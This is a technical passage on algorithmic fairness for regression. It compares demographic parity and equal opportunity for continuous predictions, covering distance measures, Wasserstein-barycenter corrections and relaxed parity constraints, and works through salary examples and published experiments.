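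In Hedden's example of people flipping coins in two rooms, equal outcome and equal opportunity both fail, even though the share of heads is the same in each room. Hedden concludes that, of eleven statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

Suppose salaries average 45 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10, and we predict each person's salary from a noisy signal. The noise has a standard deviation of 10 in group 1 and 5 in group 2, so the best predictor multiplies a signal's distance from the mean by 0.5 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 2. People who earn 55 therefore get an average prediction of 50 in group 1 and 53 in group 2, which violates equal opportunity. The predictions also vary less in group 1, which violates equal outcome.

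Whether this is as innocent as the coin case depends on why the signal is worse for group 1. The employer may never have tried to find a good test for that group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two positions under which that would matter. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. Babic and Johnson King argue that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat different ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care.

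*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises another reply, which Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. The reply is that the label on a person's coin describes that coin, whereas most machine learning judges people partly from data about others.

Hedden accepts that rooms are unlike races, which have a history of oppression and affect people's lives, and that a failure of parity can be evidence of unfairness. But one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary for fairness. The argument also mainly concerns predictions rather than the decisions people base on them. If the results are unjust, it may be better to change the decision rule or the tax system rather than the algorithm. Predictions and decisions are harder to separate in regression, where the prediction can itself be the decision, as when an insurer charges each customer their predicted cost.

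*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) makes a broader objection to common definitions of fairness, based on the view that actions should be judged only by their outcomes. On this view, a parity is valuable only when it improves people's lives, and it doesn't always do so. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases where constraints intended to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) goes further and describes the connection between an algorithm's statistical properties and what happens to people as "nebulous" at best.

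### When merit is an amount

*Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes merit from desert. Merit consists of the qualities that help an institution reach its goals, while desert depends on what people have done to earn an opportunity. Two applicants who would do a job equally well have equal merit, but if only one of them worked hard at school, that applicant may deserve the job more.

A recorded salary is a poor measure of either, because it also depends on location and bargaining. An employer might even want workers who accept low pay, in which case a low previous salary would count as merit. Heidari and colleagues describe a model that predicts what salary would improve an employee's performance, and note that this may differ from the salary the employee deserves.

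Medical costs have even less to do with what people deserve, since people rarely deserve to be ill. A high cost may indicate need, but it is a flawed measure. If a health programme uses predicted costs to allocate care, equal opportunity can mean that equally needy people get equal help. If an insurer uses the same predictions to set premiums, equal opportunity means that equally costly people pay the same premiums, which may be high because of an illness they did nothing to cause.

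Equal opportunity does not require what people deserve to be proportional to the recorded value. Replacing every salary with its logarithm leaves the condition unchanged, because people with equal salaries still have equal logarithms. The condition also does not determine how much more a person earning 90 should get than a person earning 45, since a model that predicts 45 for everybody satisfies it.

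The moral argument requires that, at every amount, people with the same recorded amount deserve the same, whatever their group. Small biases in recorded amounts therefore matter more than they do for yes-or-no labels. If a payroll system understates every salary in one group by $1,000, every comparison between the groups matches people who actually earn different salaries. With a label such as "earns more than $45,000", the same mistake changes the label only for people in that group who earn slightly more than $45,000.

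## Equal outcome for continuous predictions

The definition of equal outcome applies unchanged to regression, because it compares predictions across groups and does not involve the recorded value *Y*. But it becomes much more demanding. If two groups have the same average prediction, their predictions must have identical distributions when every prediction is 0 or 1, but not when the predictions are salaries.

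### Three levels of parity

For any two groups *a* and *b*, an auditor can ask for one of three things:

- **Mean parity:** E[Ŷ | A = a] = E[Ŷ | A = b].
- **Parity at chosen points:** P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = b) for a few selected thresholds *t*.
- **Full parity:** the same equation for every *t*, which is independence.

Full parity implies both mean parity and parity at chosen points. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls full parity "strong" demographic parity and mean parity "weak". Parity at chosen points is usually between the two in strength, but it does not guarantee equal averages. Suppose predictions are normally distributed, with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in one group, and mean 40 and standard deviation 15 in the other. A threshold of 70 is two standard deviations above the mean in both groups, so 2.3 per cent of predictions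 in each group exceed it, even though the averages differ by 10.

The chosen points can also be ranks, such as the median. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) show in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* that the two versions are usually equivalent. Requiring half of each group to fall below 45 is the same as requiring a median of 45 in each group. They argue that rules in practice often concern only a few such points. For example, British and European pay-transparency rules require employers to report median and quartile figures, and American lending audits compare approval rates at lenders' cutoffs.

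### Why equal averages are not enough

Suppose predictions are normal with standard deviation 10 in one group and 15 in the other, and both groups have a mean of 50, so mean parity holds. If an employer interviews everyone with a prediction above 70, it interviews 2.3 per cent of the first group and 9.1 per cent of the second. The ratio of the two rates is 0.25, far below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. With a threshold of 80, the ratio falls to 0.06.

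At the other end of the scale, the second group does worse. An employer that rejected everyone below 30 would turn away 9.1 per cent of the second group but only 2.3 per cent of the first. Comparing the groups' averages would not show the difference at either end.

Unequal spreads arise easily, because the best predictions vary less when they are based on poorer information. In the earlier example, both groups have an average salary of 45, but the signal is noisier for group 1. The predictions have a standard deviation of 7.1 in group 1 and 8.9 in group 2, so only 1.7 per cent of group 1 get a prediction above 60, compared with 4.7 per cent of group 2.

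### What full parity protects

Under full parity, any decision that depends only on the prediction has the same distribution of outcomes in every group. This covers more than yes-or-no decisions with a common threshold. For example, if predicted salary determines pay bands and bonuses, each group has the same share of people in each band and the same average bonus, whatever the bonus formula.

This matters because the people who build a model often don't know how others will use it. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) note in *Fair Regression* that practitioners tend to resist tools that recommend a yes or a no, because these limit their autonomy, and prefer scores they can interpret themselves. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Fair Classification* that parity at one threshold offers little protection if someone later moves the threshold.

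Full parity does not guarantee equal acceptance rates if the groups' thresholds differ even slightly. If predictions are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in both groups, an employer that requires 60 from group 1 but 55 from group 2 accepts 15.9 per cent of group 1 and 30.9 per cent of group 2.

The same thing can happen when nobody's threshold depends on their group. Suppose a company has two offices, and predictions have this distribution for both groups in each office. The first office requires a prediction of 60 and the second requires 50. If 80 per cent of group 1 apply to the first office and 80 per cent of group 2 apply to the second, the company accepts 23 per cent of group 1 and 43 per cent of group 2. Full parity also doesn't guarantee equal acceptance rates when a decision combines the prediction with other information, such as whether the applicant has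 a degree.

### Measuring the distance from parity

Real predictions almost never satisfy full parity exactly, so an auditor needs to measure how far apart the groups are. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, or KS distance, is the largest gap between two groups' distribution functions:

KS = max over *t* of |P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = a) − P(Ŷ ≤ t | A = b)|.

It is the largest difference in acceptance rates that any common threshold could produce.

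The *Wasserstein distance* compares people of equal rank. The auditor pairs the median prediction in one group with the median in the other, the 90th percentile with the 90th percentile, and so on, and averages the gaps. If Q(u) is the prediction at rank *u* in a group, with *u* between 0 and 1, then

W₁ = ∫ |Q_a(u) − Q_b(u)| du.

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) also uses W₂, the root-mean-square gap, and W∞, the largest gap at any rank. A plot of one group's predictions against the other's at equal ranks shows the same information. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) uses such a plot, in which full parity is a line along the diagonal. In the example with unequal spreads, the line crosses the diagonal at 50 and has a slope of 1.5.

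W₁ is also the area between the two distribution functions. For scores between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that it equals the average gap in acceptance rates over all thresholds, if every threshold is equally likely. The KS distance is the largest such gap at any threshold.

A third measure is the share of the variance in predictions that group membership explains. Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018) use it in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, where they minimise squared error while keeping this share below a chosen limit. For two groups, it is the squared correlation between prediction and group:

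R² = (share of group *a*) × (share of group *b*) × (gap in average predictions)² / variance of all predictions.

The table below shows the measures for the best predictor from the salary example and for the example with unequal spreads, assuming groups of equal size.

| Measure | Salary example (means 40 and 50, both SDs 7.1) | Unequal spreads (means 50, SDs 10 and 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in averages | 10 | 0 |
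| KS distance | 0.52 | 0.097 |
| W₁ | 10 | 4.0 |
| Variance explained by group | 33% | 0% |

The share of variance does not detect the unequal spreads, because for two groups it is zero whenever the averages are equal. But it can handle several sensitive attributes at once, including numerical ones such as age, whereas the other two measures need separate groups to compare. Komiyama and colleagues also offer a nonlinear version, which can detect a model favouring middle-aged people over both the young and the old but still depends only on average predictions.

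The KS distance ignores how far apart the predictions are. If everyone in one group gets 49.9 and everyone in the other gets 50.1, the KS distance is 1, its maximum, while W₁ is 0.2. Now suppose two groups have identical predictions except that the top 1 per cent get 100 in one group and 1,000 in the other. The KS distance is 0.01 and W₁ is 9. W₁'s sensitivity to extreme values is one reason why Charpentier and colleagues prefer constraints at chosen quantiles.

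W₁ also depends on the units. Replacing salaries with their logarithms changes W₁ but not the KS distance. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) shows that if the density of predictions in one group never exceeds *C*, the KS distance is at most √(2C × W₁), so a small W₁ guarantees a small KS distance.

An auditor's conclusion can depend on the choice of measure. Holistic AI's *Regression*, a documentation page for a fairness toolkit, lists 0.1 as the acceptable limit for the largest gap over thresholds. The example with unequal spreads passes at 0.097, even though one group is four times as likely as the other to exceed 70. It fails another of the toolkit's tests, which compares the share of each group above the 80th percentile of predictions and requires a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. The shares are 15.3 and 24.7 per cent, a ratio of 0.62.

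Small samples cause a further problem because the KS distance is the largest gap, including any gap due to chance. Two random samples of 100 people from the same distribution have an average KS distance of about 0.12, so a perfectly fair model would often exceed the toolkit's limit of 0.1.

### Training a model under full parity

In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues published a general method for training regression models under full parity. It works with many kinds of model and many ways of measuring error. Recorded values and predictions are numbers between 0 and 1, and the aim is to find the model with the lowest expected loss that satisfies

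|P(Ŷ ≥ z | A = a) − P(Ŷ ≥ z)| ≤ ε

for every group *a* and every threshold *z*. The tolerance ε limits the KS distance between each group and the whole population, and it can vary by group. Two groups that both stay within ε of the population can still differ from each other by up to 2ε.

There are uncountably many constraints, one for every number between 0 and 1. The method gets around this obstacle in four steps.

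1. **Use a grid.** The method rounds each prediction down to one of *N* evenly spaced values. With a grid of 40, a prediction of 0.62 becomes 0.6. No rounded prediction lies between two grid points, so parity at the *N* grid thresholds implies parity at all the others. Rounding therefore affects accuracy but not fairness. It adds at most 1/N to the expected loss, and usually far less.

2. **Turn each prediction into yes-or-no answers.** For every threshold *z* on the grid, the model answers whether the prediction is at least *z*. Each answer has a cost. If the loss is half the squared error, a yes at threshold *z* for someone with recorded value *y* costs z − y. For a person with a recorded value of 0.6, a yes at 0.9 costs 0.3, while a yes at 0.3 costs −0.3, which is a saving. The average cost over all thresholds equals the loss of the rounded prediction, apart from a constant that doesn't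 depend on the model. The regression has become *cost-sensitive classification*, in which different mistakes have different costs, and full parity has become equal acceptance rates at each grid threshold.

3. **Adjust the costs to reduce unfairness.** If too few members of group 1 get a yes at 0.7, the algorithm makes a yes at that threshold cheaper for group 1 and more expensive for everyone else. It then trains a model on the new costs, checks how far each group still is from parity and adjusts the costs again.

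4. **Mix the models.** The final predictor picks one of the models from these rounds at random each time it makes a prediction. Parity holds approximately for the mixture, even if no single model in it satisfies the condition.

Because of the last step, two people with identical information can get different predicted salaries. Agarwal and colleagues accept this because randomization allows a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Training requires each person's group, but the finished models can work without it.

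With enough data, the mixture comes close to the lowest loss possible under the constraints. The error in a group's parity guarantee shrinks at best in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's sample size, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities.

The procedure is also slow, because a grid of 40 turns 1,000 people into 40,000 training examples. A faster version gives each person a new target value that reflects the adjusted costs, and then runs ordinary least-squares or logistic regression. In a test with 1,000 law students, one round of training took about 19 seconds with the full procedure and less than 4 seconds with the faster version. The faster version is a heuristic, so the theoretical guarantee does not cover it.

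### The 2019 experiments

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on three standard datasets. They used a grid of 40 thresholds and split each dataset in half for training and testing.

| Dataset | Size | What the model predicts | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people | Probability of earning more than $50,000 a year | Men and women |
| Law school | 20,649 students | Grade point average | White and non-white students |
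| Communities and crime | 1,994 communities | Violent crimes per 100,000 people | Majority-white and other communities |

The method greatly reduced the largest gap over thresholds, usually with little increase in overall loss, though the loss of accuracy was larger for the crime data. In the two tasks with numerical targets, it did better than an earlier approach by Johnson, Foster and Stine, which finds the most accurate linear model with zero correlation between prediction and group. For two groups, zero correlation means mean parity, so their approach does not correct differences in spread.

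On the Adult data, however, an older method that enforces parity at only one threshold achieved a slightly better trade-off than Agarwal and colleagues' method, even though the test measured the largest gap over all thresholds. They attribute this to the limitations of their shortcuts. The labels in Adult are yes or no, so only the other two datasets test regression on a numerical target.

Later researchers have tried to avoid the grid. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, argue that it can introduce approximation error and requires extra tuning. Their method gives the same prediction to people who have the same rank within their own groups. Others relax demographic parity. Wang and colleagues allow a limited Wasserstein distance between groups, while Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, propose requiring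 parity only above a threshold.

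## The most accurate predictions under equal outcome, and their cost

Agarwal and colleagues' method searches numerically for an accurate model under full parity. If accuracy is measured by squared error and the model may use group membership, there is also an explicit formula for the best predictor that satisfies independence, which Chzhen, Denis and colleagues derived in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020). They credit Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet with independently finding a similar result that also covers predictions with several components.

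### Averaging at equal ranks

The formula corrects the best predictor, E[Y | X, A], in four steps:

1. Compute the person's best prediction.
2. Find its rank among the best predictions for the person's own group, such as the 70th percentile.
3. Look up the best prediction at that rank in every group.
4. Average these predictions, weighting each group by its share of the population.

Let f(x, a) be the best prediction for someone with information *x* in group *a*. Let F_a(t) be the share of group *a* with a best prediction of at most *t*, Q_b(u) the best prediction at rank *u* in group *b*, and p_b that group's share of the population. The corrected prediction is

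Ŷ = Σ_b p_b × Q_b(u), where u = F_a(f(x, a)).

People of equal rank get the same prediction, which is enough for full parity, and the order of people within a group never changes.

In the earlier example, two groups of equal size both have a mean of 50, with standard deviations of 10 and 15. For people two standard deviations above the mean, the best prediction is 70 in the first group and 80 in the second. Equal outcome changes both to 75. For people two standard deviations below the mean, the best predictions are 30 and 20, and both become 25. The correction helps high-ranked members of the first group and hurts low-ranked ones.

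The common distribution that results is a *Wasserstein barycenter*, a kind of average of distributions. If ν_a is the distribution of best predictions in group *a*, the barycenter is the distribution ν that minimises

Σ_a p_a × W₂(ν_a, ν)²,

where W₂ is the root-mean-square gap between equal ranks. Taking a barycenter differs from pooling everyone's predictions. In the salary example, pooled predictions have a standard deviation of 8.7, while the barycenter keeps the 7.1 that each group already has.

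### Why no fair predictor does better

The proof has three parts.

1. **Set aside the unavoidable error.** The best predictor's errors are uncorrelated with anything computed from *X* and *A*. The mean squared error of any other prediction is therefore the best predictor's error plus E[(f − Ŷ)²], the average squared change from the best prediction. Only the second term depends on the choice of *Ŷ*.

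2. **Keep people in order.** Suppose the common distribution is already fixed. Within each group, the cheapest way to reach it is to give higher new predictions to people with higher best predictions. For example, if two people have best predictions of 40 and 50 and must get 44 and 48, keeping their order gives squared changes of 16 and 4. Reversing it gives 64 and 36.

3. **Choose the common distribution.** Each rank now needs one number *q* that minimises Σ_a p_a × (Q_a(u) − q)². The weighted average of the groups' predictions at that rank does this. These averages rise with rank, so together they form a valid distribution.

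### The cost in the salary example

Someone in group 1 with a best prediction of 40 is at that group's median. The median in group 2 is 50, so the corrected prediction is 45, halfway between the two medians. The gap is 10 at every other rank too, because both groups' predictions have the same spread. Every prediction in group 1 therefore rises by 5, and every prediction in group 2 falls by 5.

Each prediction moves by 5, which raises the mean squared error from 50 to 75. Predicting 45 for everybody would also satisfy independence, but the error would be 125.

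When two groups' distributions differ only by a shift, the added error is

p₁ × p₂ × (gap in average predictions)².

If the distributions also differ in shape, W₂² replaces the squared gap in averages. Full parity can then add little error. In the earlier example where salaries average 45 in both groups but the signal is noisier for group 1, the best predictor's error is 35, and full parity adds 0.9.

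Predictions change more for the smaller group. Suppose group 1 makes up 10 per cent of the population in the salary example. Its members' predictions then rise by 9, while those of group 2 fall by 1. The overall error rises by only 9, to 59, but the error in group 1 rises from 50 to 131. Predicting 40 for everyone in group 1 would give that group a smaller error, 100.

If an employer sets wages equal to these predictions, the cost depends on whom it hires. Chzhen and colleagues calculate the extra pay for two people, one from each group, who have the same rank within their groups. With a 10 per cent minority, the median worker in each group would receive 49, instead of 40 for one and 50 for the other, which is 8 more in total. An employer that hired from both groups in proportion to their size would pay no more than before.

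### Assumptions and objections

The formula depends on how error is measured. If the measure is squared error in the logarithm of salary, the formula averages logarithms, so salaries of 50 and 200 at the same rank in two groups of equal size both become 100 instead of 125. Feng and colleagues have extended the approach to other measures of error. Charpentier and colleagues object that such methods can be sensitive to extreme values and may behave poorly when distributions have several peaks or group sizes are very unequal.

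The proof also assumes that the best predictions have a density, which rules out ties. If a model predicted 40 for everyone in group 1, no fixed rule could spread those people over a continuous distribution. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding tiny random numbers to the predictions.

In practice, a developer has to estimate the best predictor from recorded values, and each group's ranks from the features and groups of additional people, whose values need not be recorded. If the smaller group contributes 10,000 of these additional people, the expected KS distance between the two groups' corrected predictions is at most about 0.06, however poor the original model is. Correcting a bad model therefore produces predictions that are nearly fair but inaccurate.

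Chzhen and colleagues interpret the formula as giving candidates the same salary if their market salaries have the same rank within their own groups. This resembles Roemer's view of effort, and it is reasonable if the groups differ only because of discrimination. It is harder to defend morally if one group is younger or has less training, because its median member may then be less qualified than the other group's.

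In the salary example, two people whose CVs give the same signal of 45 have best predictions of 42.5 in group 1 and 47.5 in group 2. The correction changes these to 47.5 and 42.5, which reverses the gap of 5. The gap also reverses for people with equal recorded salaries.

### When the model may not use group membership

The formula requires each person's group at the time of prediction, but the law may forbid using this information, or it may be missing. In the salary example, the model would then have only the signal. Any rule that gave higher predictions for higher signals would favour group 2, whose signals are higher on average. To satisfy independence, a rule must either ignore the signal or sometimes give a lower prediction to a person with a higher signal.

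Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, studied this problem for two groups. They show that the best fair prediction for a person depends on two numbers: the best prediction without group membership, and a measure of how strongly the person's features suggest one group rather than the other. They found no explicit formula like the one above, and the solution generally changes how people rank within a group.

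The model thus treats people differently according to their likely group, even though it is not given their actual group. It may also use facts that have no bearing on salary, such as a hobby listed on a CV, only because they are more common in one group. A ban on using group membership can therefore replace open differences in treatment with hidden and less accurate ones.

Guessing each person's group and then applying the usual formula generally fails to achieve parity, as Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. In the salary example, guessing group 2 whenever the signal exceeds 45 is right 64 per cent of the time. More than a third of people would therefore get the wrong group's correction, and the corrected predictions would still average 43.2 in group 1 and 46.8 in group 2.

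### Experiments on five datasets

Chzhen and colleagues tested their correction with linear models, kernel models and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They trained on 70 per cent of each dataset, tested on the rest and repeated this 30 times. The table gives average results for random forests, with mean squared error first and KS distance second.

| Dataset and target | Groups | No correction | Agarwal and colleagues | Chzhen and colleagues |
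|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 US communities, violent crime rate | Race | 0.020, 0.45 | 0.029, 0.13 | 0.033, 0.08 |
| 20,649 law students, grade average | Race | 0.046, 0.11 | 0.050, 0.04 | 0.064, 0.02 |
| US national youth survey, grade average | Race | 0.055, 0.55 | 0.065, 0.07 | 0.070, 0.03 |
| 649 Portuguese pupils, final grade | Gender | 3.59, 0.45 | 3.87, 0.07 | 4.18, 0.02 |
| 5,000 students at an unnamed university, first-semester grades | Gender | 1.31, 0.10 | 1.40, 0.02 | 1.49, 0.01 |

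The correction brought the groups closest together on every dataset, but it also had the largest error. Compared with no correction, error rose by 14 to 65 per cent. The theorem compares only predictors that satisfy independence exactly, so a method that leaves more of the gap can be more accurate without contradicting it.

The way Chzhen and colleagues tuned the models also favoured parity. Among settings with an error within 10 per cent of the lowest, they chose the one with the smallest KS distance.

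For the law students, the recorded increase in error, 0.018, looks too large to be due to parity alone. Grades lie between 0 and 1 and the initial KS distance is 0.11, so W₂² can be at most 0.11. In the slightly larger version of these data that Le Nhat and colleagues use, 92 per cent of students are white, so p₁p₂ is about 0.07. Parity should then add at most 0.008 to the error. Imperfect models and estimated ranks probably explain much of the difference.

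### Accepting less than full parity

Removing the last part of a gap adds the most error. For two groups, Wang and colleagues show that the added squared error is p₁p₂ times the average squared reduction in the gap across ranks. Halving every gap therefore adds a quarter as much squared error as closing the gaps completely.

According to research from 2026, a developer can limit the distance between groups, require parity only at chosen points, or require it only above a threshold. The table shows each approach applied to the salary example.

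| Requirement | Mean squared error | Share above 45 (group 1, group 2) | Share above 55 (group 1, group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 24%, 76% | 2%, 24% |
| Gap of at most 5 at every rank | 56.3 | 36%, 64% | 4%, 14% |
| Half of each group above 45 | 52.3 | 50%, 50% | 2%, 24% |
| Parity above 50, with 24% of each group above it | 57.0 | 24%, 76% | 8%, 8% |
| Full parity | 75 | 50%, 50% | 8%, 8% |

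### A cap on the distance between groups

Wang and colleagues' cap applies to every pair of groups, and the best correction under it depends on which version of the Wasserstein distance the developer chooses. Suppose two groups of equal size have predictions that differ by 2 at each rank in the lower half and by 10 at each rank in the upper half. The next table shows what happens when the cap is half the original distance.

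| Distance capped | Effect on gaps | Lower-half gap | Upper-half gap | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₁, the average gap | Soft-thresholding: subtract the same amount from every gap, stopping at zero | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| W₂, the root-mean-square gap | Shrinkage: multiply every gap by the same fraction | 1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| W∞, the largest gap | Clipping: reduce only gaps above the cap | 2 | 5 | 3.1 |

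Full parity would add 13. Soft-thresholding removes small gaps but can leave large ones at particular ranks. Shrinkage leaves part of every gap, and clipping leaves gaps below the cap unchanged.

No cap above zero guarantees equal treatment at every common threshold. In the salary example, halving the gap still leaves group 2 almost four times as likely as group 1 to exceed 55, which is far from meeting the four-fifths rule.

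Generali Lince and colleagues penalize group differences instead of setting a hard limit on them. With a squared W₂ penalty, everyone's prediction moves part of the way toward its value under full parity. With a penalty based on *total variation*, which depends on how many predictions differ but not by how much, some people get their full-parity predictions and others keep their original ones. The method also works without group membership, which Wang and colleagues' correction requires.

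Wang and colleagues tested their caps on census data from 207,019 Californian adults in 2018. They predicted the logarithm of income from nine features, including occupation, education and hours worked. The original model, which did not use race as a feature, explained 58.2 per cent of the variance in test data. Its predictions for white and non-white adults differed by an average of 0.19 across ranks, or about 20 per cent in income.

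With the cap set to zero, the gap in the test data fell by more than 90 per cent, while the share of variance explained fell by only 0.8 percentage points. A cap of about half the original gap avoided 61 per cent of that loss, compared with the roughly 73 per cent expected from the formula. The difference is partly because converting predictions to estimated ranks and back loses some accuracy even when the cap has almost no effect.

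A second test compared white, Black and Asian adults. White adults made up about three quarters of the sample, but the largest gap was always between Black and Asian adults. An audit comparing each group only with white adults would have missed this gap. With the cap set to zero, the largest gap fell from 0.28 to 0.08 in the test data. Each California analysis used a single split of the data, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

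### Parity at selected points

A developer sets the share of each group's predictions that should fall below certain thresholds, and Charpentier and colleagues' method finds the most accurate predictions on a grid that meet these targets. For each person, it minimizes the squared change in the prediction plus a positive or negative penalty for each threshold the new prediction falls below. It adjusts these penalties until every group meets its targets.

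Requiring half of the predictions in each group to exceed 45 adds only 2.3 to the error in the salary example, because most predictions stay the same. In group 1, the best predictions between 40 and 45 rise to just above 45. In group 2, those between 45 and 50 fall to 45.

This creates a jump. Someone in group 1 with a best prediction of 39.9 keeps it, while someone with 40.1 gets slightly more than 45. A $200 difference in the original predictions becomes a difference of more than $5,000. The shares above 55 do not change.

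Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen points can hide disparities elsewhere, and that companies could use the method for superficial compliance. Pay targets at the quartiles, for example, would barely constrain who gets the highest salaries. The researchers recommend publishing the chosen points, testing alternatives, and checking errors and smaller subgroups.

### Parity only in the upper tail

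Le Nhat and colleagues propose parity above a threshold, which suits decisions that concern only people with high predictions, such as which patients should receive intensive monitoring. The developer can fix the share of each group above the threshold or let the method find the share that makes the predictions most accurate.

When the share is fixed, people ranked high enough to be in the upper tail get the average across groups that they would get under full parity, or the threshold if that average is below it. Everyone else keeps their original prediction, capped at the threshold.

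In the salary example, suppose the threshold is 50 and 24 per cent of each group must exceed it. Predictions for the top 24 per cent of group 1 rise by 5, and those for the top 24 per cent of group 2 fall by 5. The next 26 per cent of group 2, whose best predictions lie between 50 and 55, all get exactly 50, which erases the differences between them. The correction also leaves nobody in group 1 with a prediction between 45 and 50.

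Le Nhat and colleagues tried the method on the law-school and crime data and on house values in northern and southern California. As they raised the threshold, accuracy approached that of the original model, but the overall difference between groups grew.

Tail parity does not protect people below the threshold. If the employer in the salary example later lowered its cutoff from 50 to 45, it would accept 24 per cent of group 1 and 76 per cent of group 2, the same shares as without correction.

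## Equal opportunity for continuous values

The formula for equal opportunity, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, is the same for salaries as for loan decisions, but it must hold at every salary. Predictions for people who earn $45,000 must have the same distribution in both groups, and so must predictions for people who earn $45,001.

Salaries also have no class of qualified people whose acceptance rates an auditor could compare, so researchers have proposed several substitutes for the exact condition. The salary example can be used to check these substitutes because it shows exactly which models satisfy equal opportunity.

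### The pull toward the group mean

In the salary example, the best predictor goes halfway from the group mean to the signal. The signals of people who earn *y* average *y*, so their predictions average

E[Ŷ | Y = y, A = a] = 0.5 × y + 0.5 × (mean of group a).

People who earn 50 therefore get an average prediction of 45 in group 1 and 50 in group 2. The gap is 5 at every salary because it is half the difference between the group means.

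Aigner and Cain describe the same pattern as an apparent paradox. An employer who pays all workers their expected productivity still pays members of the group with the lower average less at every level of ability.

The equal-outcome correction reverses this gap. People who earn 50 then get an average prediction of 50 in group 1 and 45 in group 2.

Ignoring group membership closes it. Among people with the same salary, signals have the same distribution in both groups, so any rule that uses only the signal satisfies equal opportunity exactly. To find the most accurate straight line, treat both groups as one population. Salaries then have a variance of 125, of which 25 comes from the difference between the groups, and signals have a variance of 225. The slope is 125/225, which gives

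Ŷ = 20 + 0.556 × X.

People who earn 50 now get an average prediction of 47.8 in both groups. The mean squared error is about 55.6, compared with 50 for the best predictor and 75 under equal outcome. The rule still pulls predictions toward a mean, but now toward the overall mean of 45, so predictions are on average 2.2 too high in group 1 and 2.2 too low in group 2.

This solution requires the noise to have the same distribution in both groups. In general, according to *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), a model that makes no random choices can satisfy equal opportunity only under a restrictive condition.

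### Cutting salaries at a threshold

The simplest substitute is to turn salary back into a yes-or-no label. An auditor counts everyone who earns more than some amount as a high earner, then checks for true-positive parity, which means that the model predicts salaries above that amount for the same share of high earners in each group.

The verdict can depend on the amount. Suppose each group has four people, with the following salaries and predictions.

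| Recorded salary | Predictions in group 1 | Predictions in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| 80 | 80 and 80 | 60 and 80 |

With a threshold of 50, everyone is a high earner. The model puts three of the four people in group 1 above the threshold and all four in group 2, so it appears to disadvantage group 1. With a threshold of 70, only the people who earn 80 are high earners, two in each group. The model puts both above the threshold in group 1 but only one in group 2, so it now appears to disadvantage group 2.

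The choice of threshold also matters with real data. The Adult data, which Agarwal and colleagues used in their experiments, record only whether people earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. They reconstructed the dataset from the original survey, including incomes in dollars, and trained a separate model for each threshold from $6,000 to $70,000.

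The gap in true positive rates varied substantially with the income threshold. Enforcing equal rates also reduced accuracy much more near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. At high thresholds, too few people earned enough for Ding and colleagues to compare methods reliably.

A model that satisfies equal opportunity at every salary can still violate it when a threshold is applied to its predictions. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, proved a similar result for psychological tests on which people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. If ability is normally distributed with the same spread in two groups but different means, such a test accepts a larger share of the suitable people in the group with the higher mean.

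In the salary example, with a threshold of 45, the rule that uses only the signal predicts salaries above the threshold for 71 per cent of high earners in group 1 and 79 per cent in group 2. High earners in group 1 are closer to the threshold, earning 51.4 on average compared with 55.1 in group 2, so noise pushes more of their predictions below it. Borsboom and colleagues note that equal rates would require different cutoffs for the two groups, which many people consider unfair.

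### Dividing salaries into bins

Several bins preserve more detail than a single threshold. Oneto, Donini and Pontil, in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, let the user choose the bins and treat all values in the same bin as indistinguishable. A university might decide, for example, that differences of less than 5 per cent of the mark range don't matter. For each bin *k*, they compare the groups' values of

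P(Ŷ in bin k | Y in bin k, A = a),

which is the share of people in the bin whose predictions land in the same bin. With two bins, this is equal opportunity for yes-or-no decisions. The method can also divide a numerical attribute such as age into bins, so it doesn't need ready-made groups.

With more than two bins, the measure does not distinguish predictions that are too low from those that are too high. Suppose that in both groups, 60 per cent of people who earn between 40 and 50 get predictions in that range. The rest get predictions that are too low in group 1 and too high in group 2. The measure shows no difference between the groups in this bin.

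The measure also averages over bins, which can hide a large gap in one of them. With two groups and 20 bins, a gap of 40 percentage points in one bin and none elsewhere gives a score of only 0.01, where 0 is perfectly fair.

Because this measure is hard to optimise, Oneto and colleagues instead train their models to equalise the groups' average predictions within each bin. This criterion accounts for the direction of mistakes, but even a perfect model fails it slightly. In the salary example, a perfect model has a gap of 0.8 in the bin from 40 to 50. Bins half as wide would reduce this gap to about 0.2, but each would contain about half as many people.

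### Comparing averages at each salary

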